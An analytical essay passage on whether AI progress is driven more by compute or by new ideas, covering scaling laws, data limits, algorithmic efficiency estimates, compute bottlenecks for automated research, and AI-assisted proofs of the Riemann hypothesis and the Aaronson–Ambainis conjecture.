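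Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score them. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe a 2023 study by Schaeffer and colleagues of GPT models doing arithmetic. Larger models seemed to acquire the skill all at once when an answer counted only if every digit was right, but the improvement was gradual when the researchers measured how far each answer was from the correct one. It can also be hard to know what a test measures. People who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the others, which is why psychologists think the test measures a general ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite an analysis in which language models' results did not show this pattern, so an IQ score for a model may mean very little.

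The claim about intelligence can be tested once someone names an ability in advance. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a sceptic's LessWrong post from when GPT-3 was the state of the art, named abstract reasoning. It forecast that larger models would stay weak at this compared with their other skills, and that their abstract reasoning would achieve little. The second half of the forecast has failed, since AI systems now prove open conjectures. This only partly vindicates pre-training, because those systems also went through a great deal of reinforcement learning.

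We can also infer little from a scaling law about kinds of data the model has not seen. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web pages and tested them on books and Wikipedia. The error was higher there by a roughly constant amount, and it fell as the error on web pages fell. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best balance of weights and data was nearly the same for computer code as for other text. Both results concern things people have written, and neither gives any reason to expect the same curve for data from a robot's sensors or laboratory measurements.

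### The record since 2025

The research group Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. The best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, according to an Epoch AI analysis published in September 2026. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead with 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. This is 13 points above Claude Fable 5's score five months before, nearly a year's progress at the earlier rate, although five months is too short to establish a new trend.

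FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, also from Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10% in early 2026, while Fable 5 reached 88% on a revised version of the tier. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The first and last scores are not strictly comparable because of the revision, but it cannot account for a rise of this size. Tier 4 saturated in 14 months, and Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years.

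These records are strong evidence that progress has not stalled, but weaker evidence about returns to compute, because they plot ability against time rather than compute and because, as with ARC-AGI-3, developers changed several things at once.

A comparison between countries comes a little closer to measuring the returns to compute. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts America's advantage over China in computing power at around tenfold and its lead in model capability at about seven months, or about eight points on the older trend of the Epoch index. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. So people in the industry treat compute as a binding constraint. But if ten times the compute gives a lead of only seven months, other things matter too. The gap probably understates the effect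 of compute, since companies that are behind can copy published methods and train on a leading model's answers.

### The supply of text

Chinchilla's formula requires text as well as chips, and it assumes that the model sees each piece of text only once. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion weights should train on 26.5 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion weights on 292 trillion. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if the trends of the time continued.

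On the original fit, halving the data term of the loss from its value at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 17 trillion tokens, close to what Llama 3 used. A second halving takes about 200 trillion and a third about 2,400 trillion, more than even the high estimate of how much human text exists. The corrected fit requires less data, but its third halving still takes about 410 trillion. Sutton was therefore right that human text would run short, and buying more chips does not fix that shortage.

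Developers can have models write more text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* by training more than a thousand models. Training only on web text that a model had rephrased worked no better than training on ordinary web text. But when the amount of data was large, a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary text reached the same error five to ten times faster than ordinary text alone. Rephrasing extends the supply of training text, but it adds no new observations of the world, such as the results of experiments that nobody has run.

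### Returns to practice and to thinking time

Reinforcement learning needs problems and a way to mark the answers, but no new text. Amodei says its returns follow the same pattern as those of pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. Performance followed an S-shaped curve, rising and then levelling off toward a ceiling. With a good training recipe, the researchers could predict the result of a run of 100,000 chip-hours from its early stages, which supports Amodei on predictability. But different recipes had different ceilings. Some changes only made training faster, while others raised the ceiling, and a developer with a poor recipe could not have closed that gap by using more chips.

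Reinforcement learning may create new abilities or only make existing ones more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when each model had many attempts. Reinforcement learning had made good answers more likely but had narrowed the range of approaches the models tried. The experiments used far less training than current frontier models receive, so they do not show the limits of reinforcement learning today.

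Inference compute has a similar pattern of returns. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a model make repeated attempts to fix faults in real software. The model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, at least one attempt succeeded for 56% of them. If every fault had been equally hard, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them, so for many of the rest the chance of success per attempt must have been tiny or zero. More attempts can turn a small chance into a likely success, but they do little when the chance is almost zero, unless better training raises it.

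### Were these new kinds of scaling ideas?

A critic can object that training models to reason in steps and rewarding them for answers a program can check were new ideas. If pre-training was reaching its limits and these ideas kept progress going, the record since 2025 is as much evidence for the importance of ideas as for the importance of scale.

The objection is sound against anyone who says that no new ideas were needed, but Sutton and Gwern do not say this. Sutton writes that computation won once somebody found a way to use it, and Gwern's hypothesis assumes that researchers have already found an architecture that scales. Amodei's list of inputs includes an objective that keeps working at any scale, and he could fairly count checkable answers as one. But if every successful new objective can be counted after the fact, nothing could refute the list. The scale-limited thesis has more content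 if it means that such ideas are few, fairly easy to find, and of little use without a lot of compute.

The objection does not help Thomas or Deutsch much, because rewarding correct answers is an engineering idea, not a theory of intelligence. It would help them if the returns to each successive way of using compute levelled off and each replacement took longer to find than the last.

The gains from reinforcement learning also depend on checking the model's work, which is easy for FrontierMath problems because they have definite answers. Returns measured on mathematics may therefore overstate how much compute can help in sciences where tests are slow.

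## How much progress came from ideas and how much from compute

To compare what ideas and compute have each contributed, researchers usually ask how much compute a better method saves.

### Measuring ideas in units of compute

Algorithmic progress is the reduction, due to better methods, in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Suppose a 2020 model needed 900 units of compute to reach a certain score and a 2022 model needed only 100. Methods became nine times as efficient in two years, which is a factor of three per year. Few pairs of models have the same score, so researchers estimate this rate by fitting a formula to many models at once.

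Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They took Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, left out the error of a perfect predictor, and added the date:

L = (A / N^a) × e^(−g × t) + (B / D^b) × e^(−h × t)

N and D are again the numbers of weights and training tokens, and t is the number of years since a reference date. The constants g and h describe how fast each part of the error falls when N and D stay the same. Their fitted values show how much N and D could shrink each year without raising the error.

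By this method, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, so methods became roughly 2.8 times as efficient each year, with an uncertainty range of about 1.8 to 5.3 times. At the central estimate, methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023, while developers increased the compute they used by about a million times. On a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally, compute accounts for 58% of the combined increase. A separate calculation by Ho and colleagues credited compute with 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance.

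No pair of models in the data showed a saving close to 22,000-fold. Developers also tended to adopt new methods and bigger budgets together, so their effects are hard to separate. The formula also counts better training text as a better method.

Estimates of how much compute new ideas save leave out ideas that make something possible for the first time. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 image classifier had fallen 44-fold by 2019. It warns that this figure may greatly understate progress, because older methods could have reached some new abilities only with an astronomical amount of compute, if at all.

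### Gains that appear only at large scale

The formula also assumes that a good idea saves the same fraction of compute in a small model as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small transformers and swapping modern components for older ones. Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. They then combined the improvements, including the switch from the LSTM (an older network that reads text one token at a time) to the transformer. This cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

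The missing gains may come from ideas that become more valuable as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of up to about 29 million weights. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating the curves to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a saving of 352 times for an early transformer. Hoffmann and colleagues' better balance between weights and data multiplies that saving by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by about 2.6, for a total of about 3,360 times. The two ideas that depend on scale, the transformer and the better balance, account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

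The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and a slightly different slope for the LSTM's curve would change the result considerably. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so some of the gap may come from better tuning. Still, the experiments make it plausible that much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of new methods came from a few old ones that yielded larger gains as compute increased.

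The apparent rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all relative to ordinary transformers, over which they have a constant twofold advantage.

### Estimates from 2026

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimated that better methods and data make training about 10 times as efficient each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Unlike Ho and colleagues' estimate, this one includes the later stages of training. Anson Ho, who wrote the piece, finds the number suspicious because, at that rate, training would have become about a million times as efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs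 are fairly similar.

His explanation combines ideas that help at large scale with better data. Some of the data comes from larger models, and researchers usually don't count the compute used to train those models. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of that model's training compute.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Using both cut it by a factor of about 15, far less than the 44 expected if the gains multiplied. The tests consisted mostly of easy multiple-choice questions, and careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can absorb poorer text. Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on the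 models was unimportant, since much of it stopped large training runs from breaking down.

Estimates of how fast algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to match an existing model can be far higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that this compute falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. One critic replied on LessWrong that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily beat them on efficiency.

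In the MIT study *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Methods shared across the field became 7.5 times as efficient over that period, while the compute used to train the best model grew about 5,000-fold. By their formula, a model scoring 20% on a broad knowledge test would reach about 33% with the better methods alone and about 82% with the extra compute alone. They attribute 80 to 90% of frontier performance to compute. Methods mattered more for small models. The compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold.

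This is strong evidence that companies reached the frontier by spending more on compute, but the formula gives every model the same gain from a tenfold increase in compute. Nearly all the models were already transformers, so the results count the transformer's advantage at large scale as a gain from compute. In addition, the best model in the sample was GPT-4.5. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training a smaller model.

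### Why the share has no single answer

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a deliberately extreme formula for ideas that work only with enough compute:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, T is training compute and A is the quality of the methods. The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T, so better methods don't help until there is enough compute to use them.

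Suppose A and T both rise from 1 to 100. Capability rises from 1 to 10,000, but each input's share of the credit depends on which rises first.

| Order of events | Gain when ideas improve | Gain when compute grows | Ideas' share (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows first | 100 times | 100 times | 50% |
| Ideas improve first | None | 10,000 times | 0% |
| Average of the two orders | – | – | 25% |

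Ho and colleagues averaged over different orders in this way to get their range of 60 to 95% for compute. The average is a reasonable convention, but it does not predict what would happen if one input stopped growing. In the example, ideas get a quarter of the credit, yet capability would be 100 instead of 10,000 without them, and would still be 1 without the compute.

Compute may also have influenced which ideas people looked for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed methods suited to large models because they expected budgets to keep growing. If chips had been scarcer, researchers might have put more effort into methods that help small models. Algorithmic progress would therefore not necessarily stop if compute stopped growing, although it would probably slow while researchers changed direction.

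### Can research effort replace compute?

Whether ideas or compute limits research now depends on how well research effort can make up for a shortage of compute, and dividing up past gains between the two does not show this. A team with few chips might choose its experiments more carefully, but it still needs compute to run them.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If effort E and experimental compute K have equal weight, research output is

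R = (0.5 × E^r + 0.5 × K^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

If effort E and compute K both start at 1, R is also 1. Effort then rises to 100 while compute stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, r is −1 and R rises to 1 / (0.005 + 0.5), or about 1.98. Even unlimited effort could not raise R above 2, because the compute term stays at 0.5. If σ is 2, r is 0.5 and R rises to (5 + 0.5)², or about 30.

| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the effort | Output with unlimited effort |
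|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

The value 0.7 comes from an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an argument that AI research might be similar, in which case a shortage of compute would soon stop any acceleration from research effort alone. However, an estimate from manufacturing is weak evidence about AI research.

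Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, that would suggest that compute and researchers can readily replace each other. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, at which the hundredfold rise in effort would increase output about 35-fold.

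They then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Chips became cheaper, but frontier models grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without more frontier-size experiments.

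The data are not enough to show which of these estimates is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always one third of training compute. It would matter little if the true ratio were a different constant. But assuming any constant ratio means assuming that the number of frontier-size experiments never changed, and the lower estimate is supposed to measure the effect of that number.

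Some practical evidence suggests a low elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. But a commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* points out that compute for experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and research labour by only three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, much of that extra compute should have been wasted, unless compute had been extremely scarce at the start. A low elasticity could also fit this history because useful experiments have grown larger.

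Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The answer will matter more if AI can do the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems need about as much compute to run as present ones. At an elasticity of 0.5, they could at most double research output until OpenAI got more compute for experiments.

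Later work adds other possible limits. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so an AI that does its current tasks more efficiently may help less than one that can do tasks only people could do before. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that progress may also depend on how well millions of automated researchers can divide their work and combine the results.

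### When compute can buy ideas

Companies already use most of their research compute to look for ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Until recently, people decided which experiments to run.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether AI models could make those decisions. They created eight research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. An AI model or a human expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent did the programming for everyone. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single chip. A model counted as twice as efficient as the best human attempt if it needed only 20 hours to reach a score that took the human attempt 40.

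Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best attempts by a group of 24 human experts, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the best models at any given time has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores, measured relative to the experts' scores, doubled about every 15 months throughout. Recent models have therefore become much faster at reaching a good result, while the quality of their best results has risen more slowly.

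More thinking also reduced the need for experiments, so inference compute replaced some experimental compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while it waited for results, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38% and its total cost by 53%. The model wrote down predictions in advance and set criteria for abandoning experiments. This one comparison is uncertain enough to be consistent with no gain, but efficiency rose with the amount of thinking across all four settings they tried.

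Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Most tuned or combined known methods, and a few changed a component, but none introduced a new one. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so the test is weak evidence on whether models are worse than people at inventing methods. It does show that much useful research consists of choosing and combining known ideas, and that spending on compute can now produce this kind of work. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

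The problems also suited AI systems unusually well, because each had a clear score that took only minutes to compute. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The models were also worse than the experts at judging results. The best experts measured how much a score varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

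If AI systems come to supply most new ideas, compute could become the main limit on finding ideas as well as on using them. Progress would not automatically accelerate, because ideas may become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would start to sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity while its models gained 16 points, which is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they expect the gain per point to increase, so the threshold may not be far off.

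### Where deep-learning theory has helped

The theory of deep learning is an attempt to explain how networks behave during training. It is much narrower than a theory of intelligence, but it has reduced the compute needed for scaling in at least one case, the choice of learning rate.

The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the weights. A rate that is too high makes training unstable, and one that is too low wastes compute. Developers can try many values on a small model, but this is impractical for a model that takes months to train. The best value for a small model is often wrong for a large one.

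Wider networks may need smaller training steps, as a simplified calculation shows. Each unit in a network adds up weighted signals from all n units in the previous layer. Suppose the signals have size 1 and a training step moves every weight by s, in directions that reinforce one another. The total then changes by about n × s. With 100 units and s = 0.001, the change is 0.1. With 10,000 units it is 10, which may be enough to disrupt training. Making the step 100 times smaller in the wider network brings the change back to 0.1.

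Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out rules of this kind for whole networks in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), using the mathematics of extremely wide networks. They tuned a model with 40 million weights and transferred its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model outperformed the published results of the GPT-3 version of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as training the large model.

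Researchers can often get similar help from trial and error. Patel and Han tried different learning rates on a few small models and fitted a formula that predicted good rates for other models. Gundlach and colleagues did much the same. Larger advances, such as the transformer and a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of data, have also come mainly from experiments.

However, trial and error can mislead researchers. They long believed that the simplest form of gradient descent was inherently worse for transformers than Adam, a method that adjusts the step size for each weight. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work in which the difference was very small with the right settings. They also warn that researchers might discard a method because it does worse than its rivals in small models, even though it would do better in large ones.

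A theory that predicted which small-scale results would reverse at larger scale could save a lot of compute. Whitfill and Wu's model includes a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a test at one thousandth of full size were reliable, the same chips could test a thousand times as many ideas. The rules for learning rates allow something like this for a few training settings. For new architectures and new kinds of data, researchers still have to train larger models to find out whether small-scale results hold.

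## Discoveries made with AI, and skills still missing

AI systems can already choose and combine known methods more efficiently than human experts on some research problems. Discovering something new is harder, and several cases from 2026 help us judge whether AI can do it. In each case, it matters who proposed the ideas, who or what criticised them, and whether anyone ended up with an explanation.

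### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers such as 2, 3, 5 and 7 become rarer among larger numbers, and a formula estimates how many there are below any limit. There are 78,498 below a million, and the formula is off by about 130. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a property of a related function, the zeta function, that nobody could prove for 167 years. The property implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit.

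On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. In an accompanying statement, he traces the argument back to Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 proved a similar result for a simpler arithmetic in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method puts an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, so there are at most 100 solutions. If each solution is a tenfold zero, there are at most ten solutions. Mathematicians use derivatives to check how many times a zero is repeated. For example, (x − 3)² has a double zero at 3 because its value and its slope are both zero there. A whole number has no slope, so the method is hard to repeat in ordinary arithmetic.

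Alpöge had been combining two different ideas in a much simpler setting, and he steered Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem, which led them to chains of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries, and each further lift acts like extra multiplicity. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge singles this out from tens of such contributions and writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

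The work took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science (2026). Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Alpöge has not revealed his prompts or compute budget, so the exact division of labour is unclear, but Claude was not working autonomously. Thomas's idea of borrowed intelligence fits the early stages, when a person with decades of preparation chose the direction, but it fits the later stages poorly, because by then Alpöge had little mastery of the mathematics and relied on Claude for it.

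### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments, as about 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows logically from the axioms and earlier steps. People used to translate proofs into Lean themselves. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn says translating a one-page textbook proof by hand takes several days or even weeks.

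A day after the release, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof. They had run it through Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of those checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. Hindustan Times explains that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in another written in a different language.

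A proof checker cannot detect whether someone has mistakenly written down an easier statement than the famous one. The two communities therefore compared the theorem in the file with Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and it matched exactly, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. These theorems include a more general result about Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and help describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

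### Whether an unread proof explains anything

Alpöge admits that he released a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. He could have published a machine-written version in ordinary prose, but it exceeded 250,000 pages and he considered it unreadable. Its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than ½ is either greater or smaller than ½. Such obvious statements make it hard for a reader to find the steps that matter.

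The certificate from Lean shows that the hypothesis is true, which most mathematicians already believed. It doesn't show why, so by itself it is not explanatory knowledge in Thomas's sense.

The proof may still contain an explanation. Deutsch requires a good explanation to be hard to vary, but this is awkward to apply here because a checker would reject almost any formal proof after a random change to one line. A better test is whether the main ideas are hard to replace and work elsewhere. It is a good sign that the proof extends to Dirichlet L-functions and that the length of the chain follows from what each lift has to do. However, Alpöge warns that his account of the parts where Claude is the expert paraphrases a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense".

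Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft exposition for other mathematicians. If they extract a short argument from the code, it would be strange to say that the explanation didn't exist until somebody read it. But the code may turn out to be mostly calculation that nobody can shorten. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains ideas useful in other areas.

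### A proof that experts can follow

Two weeks before the Riemann announcement, the start-up Physical Superintelligence released a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which roughly describes when quantum computers can be far faster than ordinary ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had presented the conjecture in a 2008 lecture. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* (Aaronson, 2019), he welcomed a 19-page proof by Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein, who later withdrew it.

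The conjecture concerns functions of many bits. If a quantum program reads its input T times, its chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits of degree at most 2T. According to the theorem, unless such a polynomial is nearly constant, flipping one particular bit changes its value appreciably on average. An ordinary computer can read that bit, then find and read the next one, until the remaining polynomial is nearly constant. Therefore, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary computer.

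The central new step links influence to certificates. A certificate is a set of bits that settles the answer whatever the other bits are, and its cost is the number of bits in it. For a function f whose answer is 1 or 0, the largest influence of any bit is at least

4 × (average of 1/cost, counting only inputs where f = 1) × (average of 1/cost, counting only inputs where f = 0)

Both averages run over all inputs, and the uncounted ones contribute zero. Suppose three people vote and the majority wins. Any two matching votes settle the result, so each certificate contains two votes. Half of the possible vote combinations end in "yes" and half in "no", so each average is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the formula gives a minimum influence of 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25. The actual influence is 0.5, because a voter decides the result whenever the other two disagree. The full proof uses a more flexible certificate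 that gives each bit a weight. Other researchers had already shown that low-degree polynomials have small certificates of this kind, so these polynomials must have an influential bit.

*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) states that AI models produced the mathematical statements. David Turturean chose the problem and built the software around an unreleased Anthropic model. Some copies of the model searched for existing ideas, others proposed, combined and tested new ones, and others supervised. The system had a complete proof on the third day, according to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026), and Lean accepted the final version. This is a much clearer example than the Riemann case of an AI system both proposing and criticising ideas.

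People then understood the result quickly. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) rewrote the proof as four main steps and connected each to earlier work, with some help from Anthropic's public models. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, Aaronson thinks the proof is correct but does not fully understand it.

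Other mathematicians could also use the new certificate inequality. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) describes a team that had spent four months on another approach, with help from ChatGPT, but still lacked one necessary ingredient. A special case of the inequality supplied it. A machine's conjecture, tested by a machine, gave people an argument they could follow and a tool they could reuse. This meets most of the standards Popper or Deutsch could set for a mathematical explanation, although a person had chosen the problem.

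### Calculations without a new theory

In physics, AI has a strong record at calculation but has shown little beyond it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists, a typical one of which would take a world expert about a day or less. In one problem, the solver has to simulate a fluid flowing over a flat plate and measure the disturbances that develop. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write programs, got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of about $2.33 per problem. Several of its answers looked wrong until the experts found mistakes in their own solutions.

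Astra still solved 46 problems without web access, which suggests that it has memorised much of the physics literature. The problems require applying known techniques to slightly different cases. Before the model began, people had chosen the theory, asked the question and turned it into a calculation. Chandra and colleagues think agents still do these parts of research poorly. In their experience, agents spend too much effort on details that physicists find uninteresting. They are also bad at noticing that a problem is too hard and switching to an easier one that is just as interesting.

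None of the five systems solved the remaining problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. This is closer to forming a theory than the other problems are, since it means working backward from a result to a rule. But failure on one problem proves little, especially as Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution played on the wording of the question.

### Evolving a program

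FunSearch, which Google DeepMind described in 2023, shows the loop of proposing and testing in a simple form. One of its problems resembles the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three values. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, their values are all the same or all different. A player can lay out at most 20 of the 81 cards without making a set. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and the largest known collection without a set had 496.

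The researchers wrote a program that adds cards one at a time, but left out the function that decides which card to try next. A language model wrote many versions of that function. Another program ran each version, counted the cards it laid out and stored the result. The system then showed the model some of the best functions so far and asked for an improvement. After a very large number of attempts, one function produced a collection of 512 cards.

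The model's weights stayed fixed during the search, and the new knowledge built up in the store of programs. The model's changes to the programs drew on what it had learned about code, unlike the random mutations of ordinary evolution. People supplied the problem, the scoring rule and most of the program.

FunSearch set a record, and because each answer was a short program instead of a list of cards, the researchers could also read how it worked. In a related problem, they noticed a symmetry in the code that they had not known about and used it to get a still better result. The search had found what they needed for an explanation, but they had to read the program to work it out.

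### An experiment in the loop

Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, applied a similar loop to biology in 2025. Its developers asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature and proposed helping the cells behind the retina clear away debris. It suggested drugs that might do this, and people tested them on cells in the laboratory. Robin then analysed the measurements and proposed what to try next.

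This led to ripasudil, a drug that doctors already used for another eye disease. Robin then suggested measuring how treatment changed the activity of the cells' genes. The results pointed to ABCA1, a pump that removes fat from cells, as a possible reason for the effect. This is the beginning of an explanation, because it involves an unseen mechanism that researchers could test by blocking the pump. The work used existing biological concepts throughout. The experiments were on cells in a dish, so finding out whether the drug saves anyone's sight would require a clinical trial.

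### Why proofs came first

A system that proposes and tests ideas depends heavily on the speed of the tests. Suppose one guess in a thousand is good. If each test takes a minute, the system can test a thousand guesses in about 17 hours. If each test takes a week and there is only one laboratory, the same search takes about 19 years.

The reliability of the test matters as much. Suppose one guess in a thousand is good, and a test passes every good guess but also 1% of bad ones. It will pass the good guess and about ten bad ones, so a guess that passes is still probably wrong. Lean almost never passes a bad proof, so a model can make a huge number of bad guesses without harm. Biologists have to spend more time checking apparent successes.

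Formal checking alone does not explain the successes, however, because Lean can only confirm finished arguments. The search also requires recognising which unfinished ideas are promising, which copies of the model did in the Aaronson–Ambainis run. That ability might carry over to science more readily than the proof checker. Engineering designs that a computer can evaluate are an intermediate case. According to Infobae, Anthropic reported in October that Claude had designed quantum circuits better than the best published ones, with almost no human help.

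### New concepts

A machine could prove many theorems using only concepts that people had given it. The certificate inequality is largely an example of this. Computer scientists had studied weighted certificates for over a decade, and the new result connects them to influence in a way nobody had found.

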